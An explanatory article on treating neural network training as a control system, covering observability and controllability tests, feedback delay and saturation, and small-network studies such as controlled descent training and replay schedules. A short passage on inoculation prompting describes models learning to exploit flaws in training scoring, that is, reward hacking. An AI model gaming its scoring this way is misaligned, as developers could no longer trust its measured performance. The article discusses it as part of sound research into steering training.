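# Control theory and the steering of neural network training by internal measurements

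## Neural network training as a controlled system

Control theory is the branch of engineering for steering systems that change over time, such as heating plants, aircraft and chemical reactors. A neural network in training is also such a system, because a computer adjusts up to billions of numbers, step after step, until the network performs well on its training data. In most training runs, engineers fix the data, the objective and the schedule of step sizes beforehand, and examine only the finished network. Some researchers want to measure what is forming inside the network during the run and correct the training in response. Whether they can depends on what they can learn from the measurements (observability), what the available adjustments can change (controllability), how late a correction arrives (feedback delay) and how large it can be (actuator saturation). Control engineers have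 a theory for each of these.

The comparison with control comes from the researchers themselves. In February 2026 Goodfire, a company that works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks), published an essay on what it calls intentional design. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes current practice as expensive guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, alter the set-up and train again. It calls training "more like an open loop control system" and says interpretability could close the loop. The essay also borrows an image from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had compared AI to a bus that nobody can slow down but that the passengers can try to steer. In Goodfire's version, the driver looks into a fogged-up rear-view mirror (a poor sensor), the steering wheel has a bad connection (a weak actuator), and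 someone turns it only once every few hours (a long delay).

Other researchers share Goodfire's ambition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes work that treats a model as a process evolving in time. Researchers in this area track internal mechanisms across successive saved copies of the network, try to forecast behaviour from early signals, and hope to intervene before undesirable behaviour emerges.

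### What happens in a training run

A neural network is a chain of simple functions. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic form, in which each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result, for instance one that turns negative values into zero. The resulting list goes into the next layer. Activations are the numbers that pass between layers while the network processes one input, so they differ from one input to the next. The weights are the same for every input, and training changes them.

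A loss function turns the network's mistakes on a batch of training data into a single number. For a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, the loss is high when the piece that actually followed had a low probability. The gradient lists how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves all the weights a short distance the opposite way:

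w(t+1) = w(t) − η g(w(t))

Here w(t) is the list of weights after t steps, g is the gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Backpropagation computes g by working backwards through the layers from the output. Most practical optimizers also keep running averages of earlier gradients, so the next step depends on these averages as well as on the weights.

The loss alone is not enough to determine what a network has learned, since many different internal arrangements give the same loss. Researchers can instead examine the activations with probes or sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to recognise a concept from the activations, such as whether the model is making something up. It needs labelled examples and detects only the concept it was trained to recognise. An SAE is a separate model that learns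 to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Many of these directions, called SAE features, match a concept that a person can name.

Goodfire used SAE features to decompose a gradient into concepts. The company fed a model a text in which the speaker does basic arithmetic in pirate speech. For each feature, it computed the inner product between the feature's direction and the gradient at that place in the network, weighted the result by how active the feature was, and averaged over the text. An inner product is large when two directions agree, so a large value marks a concept that training on this text would strengthen or weaken. The results included useful features, but also pirate speech, encouraging language, and transitional phrases that begin with "So". A model that trains on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and learns to talk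 like a pirate all the time. Goodfire would like to select among these features so that the model learns the arithmetic without the pirate speech.

### State, sensors, actuators and loops

*Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes a control system as one that measures how a system is operating, compares the measurement with the desired behaviour, computes a correction and applies it. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the set point and switches the heating on or off. Timing matters even here, because the radiators keep giving out heat after the heater is off, so a good thermostat switches it off a little early.

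The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with any outside inputs, determine how the system changes next. In training, the state consists of the weights and the optimizer's memory. A sensor is anything that measures the network during training, such as a loss, a test score, or a probe. An actuator is anything someone can adjust to change the course of training, such as the learning rate, the share of each dataset in the mix, or the reward in reinforcement learning, which may come from a probe.

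Much of the literature that joins control theory to deep learning uses a different state, and the two are easy to confuse. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues treat the activations as the state, the layers as moments in time and the weights as the control input. They start from residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to what it receives:

z(k+1) = z(k) + w(k) Σ(W(k) z(k))

The list z(k) holds the activations at layer k, W(k) is that layer's weight matrix, Σ applies the nonlinear function to each entry, and w(k) is a single number. When w(k) is small, the formula is the usual numerical method for approximating the solution of a differential equation, with depth in place of time. Training then becomes "an open-loop control design problem" of finding the sequence of weight matrices that carries each input to its proper output. Goodfire uses a similar phrase with a different meaning.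 Rodríguez Abella and colleagues treat the weights as the controls that steer an input through the layers, whereas Goodfire treats the weights as the thing to be steered, over the course of training steps.

Nguyen (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, closes a feedback loop across a language model's layers. The method pushes activations towards a desired direction as they pass through the network, accumulates the remaining error from layer to layer and damps overshoot. It corrects activations but does not train the weights. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) also treats the activations of a trained network as the state, and measures how easily the input excites each neuron and how strongly that neuron affects the output. Steering training requires treating the weights as the state, as Yang, Lopez and Müller (2026) do in *Local Observability and Moving Horizon Estimation-based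 Training of Feedforward Neural Networks*. Activations then become part of the measurement, because whatever a probe reads from them on a fixed set of test inputs is a function of the current weights.

A control loop is closed when its adjustments depend on repeated measurements of the system it steers. Engineers call this feedback. An open loop makes its adjustments without such measurements. For example, a heater on a timer runs the same programme whether the room is hot or cold. Feedforward control also does not measure the result, but computes its adjustment from a prediction, as when a boiler burns harder because an outdoor thermometer shows a drop in temperature. The reference trajectory is the path that the measured quantities should follow over time. For a thermostat with a night setting, it is the programmed temperature for each hour.

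A control textbook from Pearson calls a loop open when the controller does not use a measurement of the output being controlled, so whether training is open loop depends on which output someone wants to control. Ordinary gradient descent is a closed loop with respect to the loss, because each step computes the gradient at the current weights, and a step that went too far tends to produce a gradient that points back. The same training is open loop with respect to pirate speech, or any other trait that nobody measures during the run. Developers close a slow loop by hand when they evaluate a finished model and change the data for the next one, with a delay as long as the whole run. Goodfire's description of training as open loop therefore holds for internal traits and for the time between evaluations.

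Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, drew a similar distinction in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said that closed-loop control needs an observation system and a control system, and that interpretability can supply the observation. His example of an open-loop method was inoculation prompting, in which developers add a prompt during training that permits some bad behaviour, such as exploiting flaws in the scoring. The behaviour then no longer conflicts with the instructions, and the model is less likely to become an exploiter in general. McGrath admired the technique but pointed out that developers add the same prompt regardless of the data, even when the data is unrelated to the behaviour.

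Goodfire's dissection of a gradient falls between feedforward and feedback control. It uses the current network to predict what an example would teach, and selecting examples based on that prediction is mostly feedforward. The loop closes when someone then measures how much pirate speech the model produces and uses the result to adjust the next selection. This measurement is useful because such predictions can fail. Goodfire reports that when developers simply delete the pirate directions from the gradient, the model still learns the style in another way.

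### The linear model and its two tests

The standard theory of observability and controllability concerns linear systems, which evolve according to

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t)

The list x(t) holds the n state quantities at step t, u(t) holds the actuator settings, and y(t) holds the sensor readings. The matrix A describes how the state evolves without input from the actuators. Each column of B gives the effect of one unit of one actuator on the state, and each row of C gives the combination of state quantities that one sensor reads. Gain is the strength of an output's response to an input; with several inputs and outputs, the gains form a matrix.

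A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can bring the state to any chosen target. Stanford's *Controllability and state transfer* (2003), a set of lecture slides, derives the test. Starting from zero, one step of input can reach any combination of the columns of B. With two steps, the system's own dynamics have carried the earlier push along, which adds the columns of AB. Each further step adds another block, but after n steps the new blocks only repeat directions that were already there. An engineer therefore writes the blocks side by side,

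[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

and counts the independent directions among the columns. This count is the rank of the matrix, and the system is controllable exactly when the rank is n. The slides give a small case that fails. Two quantities swap values at every step, and the only input pushes both equally. Starting from zero, the two stay equal for ever, the rank is 1, and no input can bring about a state in which they differ.

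A system is observable if someone who knows the inputs and the sensor readings can work out the state. After the known effect of the inputs is subtracted, the sensors read Cx at the start, CAx one step later, and so on. In *Observability and state estimation*, Boyd (2012) stacks C, CA, up to CAⁿ⁻¹ into one matrix, and the system is observable exactly when this matrix has rank n. If the rank is lower, some changes to the state leave every present and future reading unchanged, so no processing of the readings can recover the state. Transposing A and turning the sensors into actuators converts the observability test into a controllability test.

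Both tests make generous assumptions. The controllability test allows inputs of any size and either sign, and this form of the observability test assumes noise-free readings.

### A model with two traits

An invented example shows what the tests can and cannot detect. Suppose we track two internal quantities in a model, its skill at arithmetic and the strength of an unwanted style, and write the state as (skill, style). Both start at zero and change only in response to training data, so A is the identity matrix. The two actuators are the weights that the developers give to two datasets. One unit of dataset 1, arithmetic in pirate speech, moves the state by (1, 1). One unit of dataset 2, plain prose without arithmetic, moves it by (0, −0.5).

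Because A is the identity, AB equals B, and letting the system run longer adds no new directions. The system is therefore controllable exactly when there are as many independent datasets as quantities to steer, as there are here. The developers want (1, 0), which is full skill and none of the style. Full skill requires a weight of 1 on the pirate arithmetic, which also raises the style to 1. Each unit of plain prose lowers the style by a half, so the plain prose needs a weight of 2 to bring the style back to 0.

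Now suppose the developers have plain prose with a total weight of only 1 for the whole run. The state ends at (1, 0.5), with half of the style left over. The rank of the matrix has not changed, so the system still counts as controllable, but the actuator has reached its limit, which engineers call saturation. If the limit were instead one unit per step, with plenty of plain prose overall, a second step would remove the rest of the style, and saturation would only make the correction take longer.

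A limit at zero is more restrictive. If the developers replace the plain prose with pirate stories that contain no arithmetic and move the state by (0, 0.5), the two datasets still push in independent directions, so the rank is still 2 and the system still passes the test. But reaching (1, 0) would require giving the stories a weight of −2, and nobody can sample a dataset a negative number of times. With weights of zero or more, every state that training can reach has at least as much style as skill, however long the run. The developers need another actuator. They could reverse the sign of the update on the pirate stories, so that training on them weakens the style. Goodfire's essay suggests that pirate text might be used in this way to remove pirate speech.

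An actuator can also be independent but too weak to be of much use. The Stanford slides measure this by the smallest sum of squared inputs that reaches the target. With the original plain prose, the sum is 1² + 2² = 5 if the developers do everything in one step, and it falls to 5/t if they spread the work evenly over t steps. If a unit of plain prose lowered the style by only 0.005, the rank would still be 2, but the required weight would be 200 and the one-step sum 40,001. For planning a training run, the size of the required input is more informative than the result of the rank test alone.

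A similar problem arises with sensors. Suppose the only measurement is a user rating equal to the sum of skill and style, because it rises equally with correct answers and with colourful speech. Models at (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1. Since neither quantity changes on its own, the next reading is the same sum, the stacked matrix has rank 1, and further ratings cannot distinguish the two models. Adding a probe that measures style alone would distinguish them.

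Skill and style could also be separated if style faded. If style halved at every step while skill stayed constant, the rating would fall from skill + style to skill + style/2, so the original style would be twice the drop. Observability therefore depends on how the traits change as well as on the measurements, and two traits that always grow together under training are harder to separate than two that change at different rates.

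The same example shows how feedback corrects for a wrong estimate. The weights 1 and 2 were chosen on the assumption that a unit of plain prose lowers the style by 0.5. If it actually lowers the style by 0.4, developers who apply these weights and stop there end with a style of 0.2. If they instead measure the result and correct it, still assuming 0.5, they add plain prose with a weight of 0.4 and lower the style to 0.04. Another round lowers it to 0.008. The true effect is a fifth smaller than they assume, so each correction leaves a fifth of the previous error. This works only if they have the sign of the effect right. If plain prose in fact raised the style slightly, each correction would increase the error, and the next correction would be larger.

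### Late corrections

Feedback has costs that an open loop does not. Åström and Murray warn that, when engineers apply it incorrectly, it can set off oscillations or runaway behaviour in a system that was stable before, and that it feeds the noise of the sensors into the system. A common cause of oscillation is delay. Let x(t) be the error in one quantity, such as the surplus of style, and let the controller take away a fraction a of the error at every step. If the latest available measurement is d steps old, the error evolves as

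x(t+1) = x(t) − a x(t−d)

The error dies out when a lies strictly between 0 and 2 sin(π/(4d+2)). At the upper limit it oscillates forever with constant amplitude, and beyond the limit the oscillations grow. The formula comes from assuming that the error is multiplied by some number r at each step, which gives a = rᵈ(1 − r). At the edge of stability, r is a complex number of length 1 and angle θ, and the length of 1 − r is 2 sin(θ/2). For a to be a positive real number, the angles of rᵈ and 1 − r must cancel, which first happens at θ = π/(2d+1). The period of the oscillation is therefore 2π/θ = 4d + 2 steps.

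| Delay d, in steps | Upper limit for a | Period of the swing at the limit, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 10 |
| 10 | about 0.15 | 42 |

With fresh measurements, a controller can remove the whole error in one step (a = 1). With measurements one step old, the same setting makes an error of 1 cycle indefinitely through 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1. For long delays, the error settles only if a is below about π/(2d+1), where d is the delay in steps, so doubling the delay roughly halves the limit on a.

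In *PipeMare*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) applied the formula to a different sort of delay in neural network training. They studied networks whose layers sit on a row of chips that work like an assembly line. By the time a gradient is ready, the weights used to compute it are several updates old. For a parabolic loss with curvature λ and a learning rate α, they proved that the limit above holds with a = αλ. In a simulation with λ = 1 and α = 0.2, a delay of 10 made the run diverge quickly, since 0.2 exceeds the limit of 0.15. They then ran a linear regression with 12 weights at many combinations of learning rate and delay. As predicted, the largest learning rate that still allowed convergence fell in inverse proportion to the delay. These results are good evidence for the formula on simple losses, where the curvature does not change during training.

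Researchers still study this kind of delay. *Mitigating Staleness in Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism via Basis Rotation* (2026) derives a condition under which it does little harm, which is that the gradient is much larger than its noise and successive updates barely differ. A late gradient is then almost the same as a current one. Delay does the most harm when the network is changing fast, which is also when someone steering by internal measurements would most want to act.

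Such measurements are seldom available at every step. Suppose the developers run their probes every 100 steps and hold the correction constant in between. Each step removes a times the last measured error, so after 100 steps the fraction 1 − 100a remains. Setting a to 0.01 cancels the error exactly by the next measurement, 0.015 overshoots by half the error, and anything above 0.02 makes the error larger every time. If analysing the probe readings takes another 100 steps, each correction rests on the previous measurement, so the row for d = 1 in the table applies to 100a, and the limit on a drops from 0.02 to 0.01. A small a keeps the loop stable but cannot make it react sooner, so a trait that forms and hardens within 60 steps may do so entirely between two measurements.

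### What the linear picture leaves out

Real training is nonlinear, and the matrices A, B and C describe it only near one point. Åström and Murray define the linear approximation at an equilibrium, a state in which the system would remain if nothing disturbed it. Away from equilibrium, a constant drift soon carries the system out of the region where the approximation holds. Training is away from equilibrium most of the time, because gradient descent is meant to move the weights. In the example above, the model would surely learn less from the hundredth unit of pirate arithmetic than from the first, so B would need revision throughout training.

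A probe or an SAE learns its directions from the activations of one version of the model. According to Goodfire, one of the hardest problems is that the meaning of a model's components drifts during training, so these tools become outdated. In the notation of the linear model, C depends on the weights. A falling probe reading might then mean that the style has faded, or that it has moved to a direction the probe does not cover. A controller that relies on the reading alone cannot distinguish these cases and will reduce its correction in both.

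Size is another obstacle. For a network with a billion weights, A would have a billion billion entries, too many for anyone to compute the rank of a matrix built from it. If A were close to the identity, controlling every weight would take about a billion independent actuators. Developers don't need that much control, since many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour and they care about a few dozen traits at most. But if x lists only those traits, it is no longer a state in the strict sense. The weights outside the list still influence the traits, and their effect enters the control loop as an unexplained disturbance. Feedback can correct for some of this disturbance if it changes slowly compared with the loop.

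A training run has no agreed reference trajectory, unlike a thermostat, which has a set point, or cruise control, for which the driver chooses a speed. People may agree that the finished model should do arithmetic and should not talk like a pirate, yet not know how strong the pirate style should be a third of the way through training. Some traits appear early and fade on their own, so a controller that suppresses them is useless or harmful. Others look negligible for a long time and then become dominant. Goodfire suggests that a language model with a written constitution could monitor what each example teaches and select what to keep. Developers would then judge every example instead of following a reference trajectory, in the hope that many sensible local choices add up to the network they wanted.

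## Small networks on which the control tests can be carried out

The rank tests for observability and controllability are infeasible for a large model, but researchers have applied them, along with related optimal-control methods, to learning in small or highly simplified networks. The results depend heavily on whether researchers define the state as the weights, the network's predictions on its training examples, or a few averages over all the weights.

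### Recovering the weights from the outputs

Yang and colleagues, control engineers at Leibniz University Hannover, treat training as an estimation problem. They assume that some ideal set of weights would fit the data up to a small error, and ask whether someone could work out these weights from the inputs and outputs alone. The ideal weights are the state, and they do not change, so the state equation is w(t+1) = w(t). The measurement is y(t) = h(w(t), u(t)), where u(t) is an input to the network and h is the function that the network computes. The input determines what can be learned about the weights from the next output, but does not change the weights.

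Because h is nonlinear, observability can depend on the setting of the weights. A setting is locally observable if some sequence of inputs produces outputs that no other nearby setting would produce. The test for this takes N inputs and computes the derivative of each output with respect to each weight, giving a matrix with one row per input and one column per weight. If the matrix's rank equals the number of weights, every small change in the weights alters at least one output, and the setting is locally observable. The test therefore needs at least as many inputs as weights.

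Yang and colleagues begin with a simple kind of network, which has one hidden layer of n units, no biases and output weights that stay at 1:

y = relu(w₁·u) + relu(w₂·u) + … + relu(wₙ·u)

The function relu sets negative values to zero. The derivative of the output with respect to wⱼ is the input u if unit j is on, meaning that wⱼ·u is positive, and zero if the unit is off. Each row of the matrix therefore contains a copy of the input for every unit that is on, and zeros elsewhere.

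Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, with weights w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). The inputs (1, −1) and (2, −1) switch on only unit 1, while (−1, 1) and (−1, 2) switch on only unit 2. The matrix is

| Input | w₁, entry 1 | w₁, entry 2 | w₂, entry 1 | w₂, entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 2) | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

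and its rank is 4, so these four inputs are enough to pin down all four weights locally. If all the inputs had positive entries instead, both units would always be on and every row would contain the same pair of numbers twice. The rank would be 2, and the outputs would reveal only the sum w₁ + w₂, however many examples there were.

Engineers call an input sequence persistently exciting when it makes a system's behavior vary enough for the measurements to determine the state. Here that means the rank condition holds. The inputs in the table are persistently exciting for this network, but inputs with only positive entries are not.

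Each input turns some hidden units on and others off, and this pattern can be written as a list of ones and zeros. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the weights are locally observable if inputs can produce n linearly independent patterns, where n is the number of hidden units. If each input has m entries, m suitable inputs for each of these patterns give the mn rows that the test needs. A network with one input and three hidden units fails the test because it has too few independent patterns. For example, if its weights a and b are positive and c is negative, positive inputs produce the pattern (1, 1, 0) and negative inputs produce (0, 0, 1). The outputs then determine c and the sum a + b, but not a and b separately.

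### Changes to the weights that leave no trace

The positive result relies on the output weights staying at 1. Suppose training also adjusts them, so that a hidden unit contributes v · relu(w·u). For any positive c, relu(cz) equals c · relu(z), so multiplying w by c and dividing v by c leaves the output unchanged for every input. With a single positive input u, the weights w = 2 and v = 3 give 6u, and so do w = 6 and v = 1. These two settings lie on a continuous curve of equivalent settings, so every hidden unit adds at least one direction in which the weights can move without changing the outputs.

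This makes the columns of the matrix of derivatives linearly dependent, whatever training inputs are chosen, and Yang and colleagues conclude that multi-layer ReLU networks in general fail the rank condition. A network with a single hidden layer also fails if its output weights are adjustable. The activation function also matters. Yang and colleagues cite a result that almost all weight settings are locally identifiable in networks without biases that use analytic activation functions (analyticity is a strong form of smoothness).

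Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, also leaves the outputs unchanged. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 orderings that compute the same function. These orderings normally lie far apart in weight space, so they only prevent an observer from identifying one setting among all possible ones. Rescaling also prevents local observability, because it produces equivalent settings that are arbitrarily close together.

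A hidden unit that stays off for every training input causes another loss. Its columns contain only zeros, so its incoming weights cannot be determined from the data. The gradient of the training loss is also zero for these weights, so gradient descent cannot change them.

Smooth activation functions have a milder version of this problem. *From Black-Box to White-Box*, by the engineer Jihoon Moon, measures it for the activations of a fixed network near one chosen input. Moon computes the controllability Gramian BBᵀ and the observability Gramian CᵀC, where B contains the derivatives of the activations with respect to the input and C contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the activations. The diagonal entries of BBᵀ give each neuron's squared sensitivity to the input, and those of CᵀC give its squared influence on the output. The square roots of the eigenvalues of BBᵀCᵀC rank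 directions in activation space by both properties together. In a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and two outputs, the largest value was 0.198 and the next was 0.003, so a single direction carried almost all of the local response.

When an input drives many neurons far below zero, both Gramians shrink, because the activation function is nearly flat there. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the slope is 0.5 at zero and about −0.01 at −3, which lowers the squared sensitivity by a factor of more than a thousand. The neurons are saturated here, rather than an actuator, but training also loses most of its ability to change their incoming weights, because the gradient for those weights contains the same slope.

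### Estimating only what the data reveal

Yang and colleagues turn their analysis into a training method using moving horizon estimation, which repeatedly fits the state to a limited window of measurements. At each step, the method finds the weights that minimize squared error on a batch of training examples. In this search, the weights may change only in directions that affect the outputs on that batch, and no hidden unit may switch on or off for any training input.

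Fixing the on-off patterns keeps the matrix of derivatives constant, so the outputs are linear in the weights and persistently exciting data remain so. The other restriction is that an update must not move the weights in directions the batch leaves unobservable. A batch of 18 examples can determine at most 18 directions in a space of 20 weights, so at least two are unobservable. Moving along those would not improve the fit, but it could undo what was learned from earlier batches. Plain gradient descent on the squared error already satisfies this restriction, because its update is a weighted sum of the rows of the matrix and so has no component in the unobservable directions.

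If all the batches together are persistently exciting and the method cycles through them, the remaining error in the weights is at most proportional to the largest fitting error. If the ideal weights fit the data perfectly, the estimate converges to them. The proof requires the starting point to have the same on-off patterns as the ideal weights.

The researchers tested this on a network with 2 inputs and 10 hidden units. They generated 90 examples from a network with known weights, added noise of at most 0.0001, and split the examples into 5 batches of 18. Starting close to the true weights, their method reduced the error to 0.005 within one pass through the data, which took 1.5 seconds. Gradient descent took 3.3 seconds, or roughly 2,000 passes at 1.6 milliseconds each. This confirms the theory, but starting close to the true weights removes much of the difficulty of learning, because every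 hidden unit already responds to the right inputs and only the strengths of the responses remain to be found.

They also trained a network with 32 hidden units on the UCI Wine benchmark. Its output weights were adjustable, so the rank condition could not hold. The researchers dropped both restrictions and instead penalised large changes from the previous estimate. Over 30 runs, the prediction error averaged 0.628, with a standard deviation of 0.015, compared with 0.639 for Adam, a standard optimizer. The gain is small, and the guarantee does not cover this version of the method. The result shows that a network can learn to predict well even when nobody could recover its weights from its outputs.

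### Labels as an actuator

The symmetries of the weights matter less if the state is the network's predictions, which are directly observable. Andersson, Varga and colleagues (2023) define the state this way in *Controlled Descent Training*. They use the training labels as the actuator, altering them at every step so that the predictions reach the true labels sooner.

They need a model of how training on one example changes the prediction on another, and take it from the neural tangent kernel. This is a matrix Θ with a row and a column for every training example. The entry for two examples is the inner product of their gradients, where each gradient lists how the prediction on that example depends on every weight. A large entry means that a training step on one example also moves the prediction on the other. Let f(k) be the list of predictions at step k, y the true labels, v(k) the changes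 to the labels and η the learning rate. For a squared-error loss, and with constant factors absorbed into η, the predictions evolve approximately as

f(k+1) = (I − ηΘ) f(k) + ηΘ (y + v(k))

This is the linear model of control theory, with A = I − ηΘ and B = ηΘ. Without label changes, the predictions converge if every eigenvalue of A is between −1 and 1. Andersson and colleagues also apply a rank test for controllability, which they call reachability. This model passes the test exactly when Θ is invertible. If two training inputs are identical, Θ has two identical rows and the test fails, since no network can give different predictions for the same input. If the two examples also have the same label, training can still converge.

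The feedback rule is equivalent to

v(k) = −K (f(k) − y)

where the gain matrix K minimises the sum, over all future steps, of the squared prediction errors plus a penalty p times the squared label changes. A standard equation of optimal control, the Riccati equation, gives K from Θ, η and p. The researchers compute K once, from the network's initial weights, and keep it constant.

Suppose there is a single training example with a prediction of 0 and a true label of 1, and that ηΘ and p are both 0.1. Ordinary gradient descent removes 10% of the error at each step. The optimal K is about 1.94, so the controller raises the label from 1 to 2.94, and the step removes 29% of the error. As the prediction approaches 1, the altered label returns to 1. If ηΘ is 3 instead, ordinary gradient descent overshoots so far that the error doubles at every step. K is then about −0.66, so the controller lowers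 the label to 0.34, and only 2% of the error remains after one step. With many examples and the same penalty for each, the controller in effect gives every eigenvector of Θ its own learning rate.

The guarantee holds only near the initial weights. In the linear model with a constant Θ, the predictions converge to the true labels. In a real network, Θ changes as the weights move, and Andersson and colleagues bound the resulting error by a quantity that grows with the square of the distance from the initial weights. Once the error is too large, Θ and K must be recomputed.

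In their main experiment, the researchers predicted house prices from 512 records, training on 70% of them in a single batch. They compared ordinary gradient descent with the controlled version over 10 random initialisations at each learning rate. The table gives the average squared error on the held-out houses, in thousandths, for the runs that did not diverge.

| Network | Initial learning rate | Gradient descent | Controlled Descent Training |
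|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 1,500 units | 1 | all runs diverged | 150 |
| | 0.1 | 3.04 (7 of 10 runs) | 1.95 |
| | 0.01 | 2.70 | 2.34 |
| | 0.001 | 5.90 | 3.72 |
| 3 hidden layers, 500 units each | 1 | all runs diverged | 2.14 |
| | 0.1 | 2.31 | 1.90 |
| | 0.01 | 3.71 | 2.62 |
| | 0.001 | 7.47 | 5.24 |

The controlled version tolerated higher learning rates, and its best result beat gradient descent's best on both networks, though testing only four learning rates makes the comparison coarse. The error of 150 shows where the linear model stops being useful. At a learning rate of 1, the wide single-layer network did not diverge, but its predictions ended further from the true labels than they began because Θ had changed too quickly for the fixed K. The linear model could also overestimate instability. At a learning rate of 0.1, it predicted instability for both networks, but ordinary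 gradient descent converged in 7 of 10 runs on the single-layer network and in all 10 on the deeper one.

Controlled training lost most of its advantage with the image network AlexNet on 256 photographs of cats and dogs. It still worked at a learning rate of 1, but both methods reached the same best error, and in some runs the controlled version began overfitting earlier. Reachability guarantees only that the network can fit its training labels, including any mistakes in them.

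This is a fully closed loop, because the labels respond to the latest predictions without delay and the gain comes from a model of the system. But it controls only how fast the network reaches given labels, not what it learns on the way. The actuator is also unusually unconstrained, because a house price can be changed to any number. A label that stands for a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so it could not be set to 2.94.

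### Schedules from a few overlaps

In some idealised networks, a few averages over the weights fully describe learning. Physicists study these networks with a teacher-student model, in which a fixed teacher network produces the labels and a student network learns to imitate it. *Optimal Protocols for Continual Learning via Statistical Physics and Control Theory* (Mori, Sarao Mannelli and Mignacco, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) uses such a model to study forgetting. Networks that learn one task and then another often lose the ability to do the first, and a common remedy, called replay, is to mix in old examples. The paper examines when to replay them.

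Their student has two hidden units and must learn two tasks, each from its own teacher. The tasks share the hidden units but have separate output weights. Every input is a list of N random numbers. The student's average error on new examples depends on its hidden weights only through overlaps, which are the inner products, divided by N, of the student's hidden weight vectors with each other and with those of the two teachers. As N grows, random fluctuations in the overlaps vanish, and the overlaps follow ordinary differential equations. In simulations with N = 20,000, the student has 40,000 hidden weights, but eight overlaps and four output weights describe its learning almost exactly.

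With so few variables, the researchers can apply Pontryagin's maximum principle, a method for finding the best sequence of control inputs. They start with a guessed schedule and compute how the overlaps change over time. They then work backwards from the end to find how much a small change in each overlap at each moment would affect the final error. They use these sensitivities to choose, at every moment, the task whose training most reduces the final error, and repeat the procedure until the schedule stops changing. The principle gives only a necessary condition for the best schedule, so a better one may exist.

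In the resulting schedule, the student first trains only on the new task. Replay begins roughly when the error on the new task has fallen to the level of the error on the old one, and from then on the two tasks alternate. To see which part of this mattered, Mori and colleagues tested two randomised versions of the schedule. Randomising the whole order while keeping the proportion of old examples gave a worse result, but keeping the initial period and randomising only the rest did about as well as the optimum.

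The calculation also shows a limit that a rank test would miss. After the hidden units have specialised, each task must still learn to ignore the unit that serves the other task. For a learning rate η and a similarity γ between the tasks, this takes a time of about

3π / (η(π − 6 arcsin(γ/2)))

in units of N training steps. With η = 1, it is 4.2 for γ = 0.3 and 27.6 for γ = 0.9. The training period in these experiments lasted only 25 units. For very similar tasks, the desired state exists and training moves towards it, but too slowly to arrive in time.

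The optimal schedule is open loop because the researchers calculate it entirely in advance from the equations. For real data, they replaced it with a simple feedback rule: the network trains on the new task until its measured error on that task matches its error on the old one, and then trains on a mix of the two. They tested this on pairs of classes from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. With few examples of the new task, training without replay worked best, and with many examples, mixing from the start came close to the best result. The feedback rule adapted to both situations and performed best overall. It requires only two test losses, which are available in any training run.

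Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, extend the method to other actuators. One of their examples is a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct clean data from noisy copies. The control is the amount of noise during training, while the noise at test time stays fixed. In the idealised model, which uses random data, the best schedule usually lowers the noise at first and raises it moderately towards the end. The resulting reduction in error was about 10–30% larger than with training at the test noise throughout. On 784 images of handwritten zeros and ones, the improvement was up to 40%. The best schedule for these images raised the noise at first and lowered it later, so the schedule found on random data would not have suited them.

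Mignacco and Mori also found that actuators cannot be tuned one at a time. In a classification task, half of the examples were hard because their irrelevant inputs were large. The student had to align with the teacher on the relevant inputs and keep its weights on the irrelevant ones small. With a constant learning rate and little regularisation, the best order was easy examples, then hard ones, then easy ones again. This order also worked best for a convolutional network on cluttered photographs. When they optimised the learning rate together with the order, the best order became easy to hard, and the learning rate dropped sharply when the hard examples began.

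In *Meta-Learning Strategies through Value Maximization in Neural Networks*, Carrasco-Davis, Masís and Saxe (2023) maximise performance over the whole training period, minus a penalty for exerting control. A schedule that minimises only the final error can neglect performance along the way. They mostly study linear networks, for which they can calculate the average course of learning. In a model with a single neuron, where the control multiplies the weight, the best strategy exerts the most control at the start, because early improvements raise performance for more of the training period. Noisier tasks justify less control, since control cannot remove the noise.

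The researchers then optimised how much a network emphasised each of three pairs of handwritten digits during training. The best schedule emphasised the easy pair, 0 and 1, before the harder 8 and 9, without dropping any pair completely. For all ten digits, they converted the optimal emphasis into the proportion of each digit in the training batches. An otherwise ordinary network learned better from these batches than from batches with equal proportions. In another experiment, the task switched every 1,800 steps, and the optimal control began to act before each switch, which reduced the jump in the loss. A feedback controller could not do this, because it responds only after the loss has risen.

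*Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (2026) deals with active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples people should label. Other researchers have used optimal control to select training data for language models.

### Which results carry over to large models

Full observability of the weights does not carry over to large models, both because of the size of the matrix and because these models have many more symmetries than the small ReLU networks. Mignacco and Mori describe a simple model of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates different parts of a text. Its attention scores depend on the product of two weight matrices. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse does not change the product. For an attention head of dimension 128, a common size, this allows 128² = 16,384 independent changes that leave every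 output unchanged.

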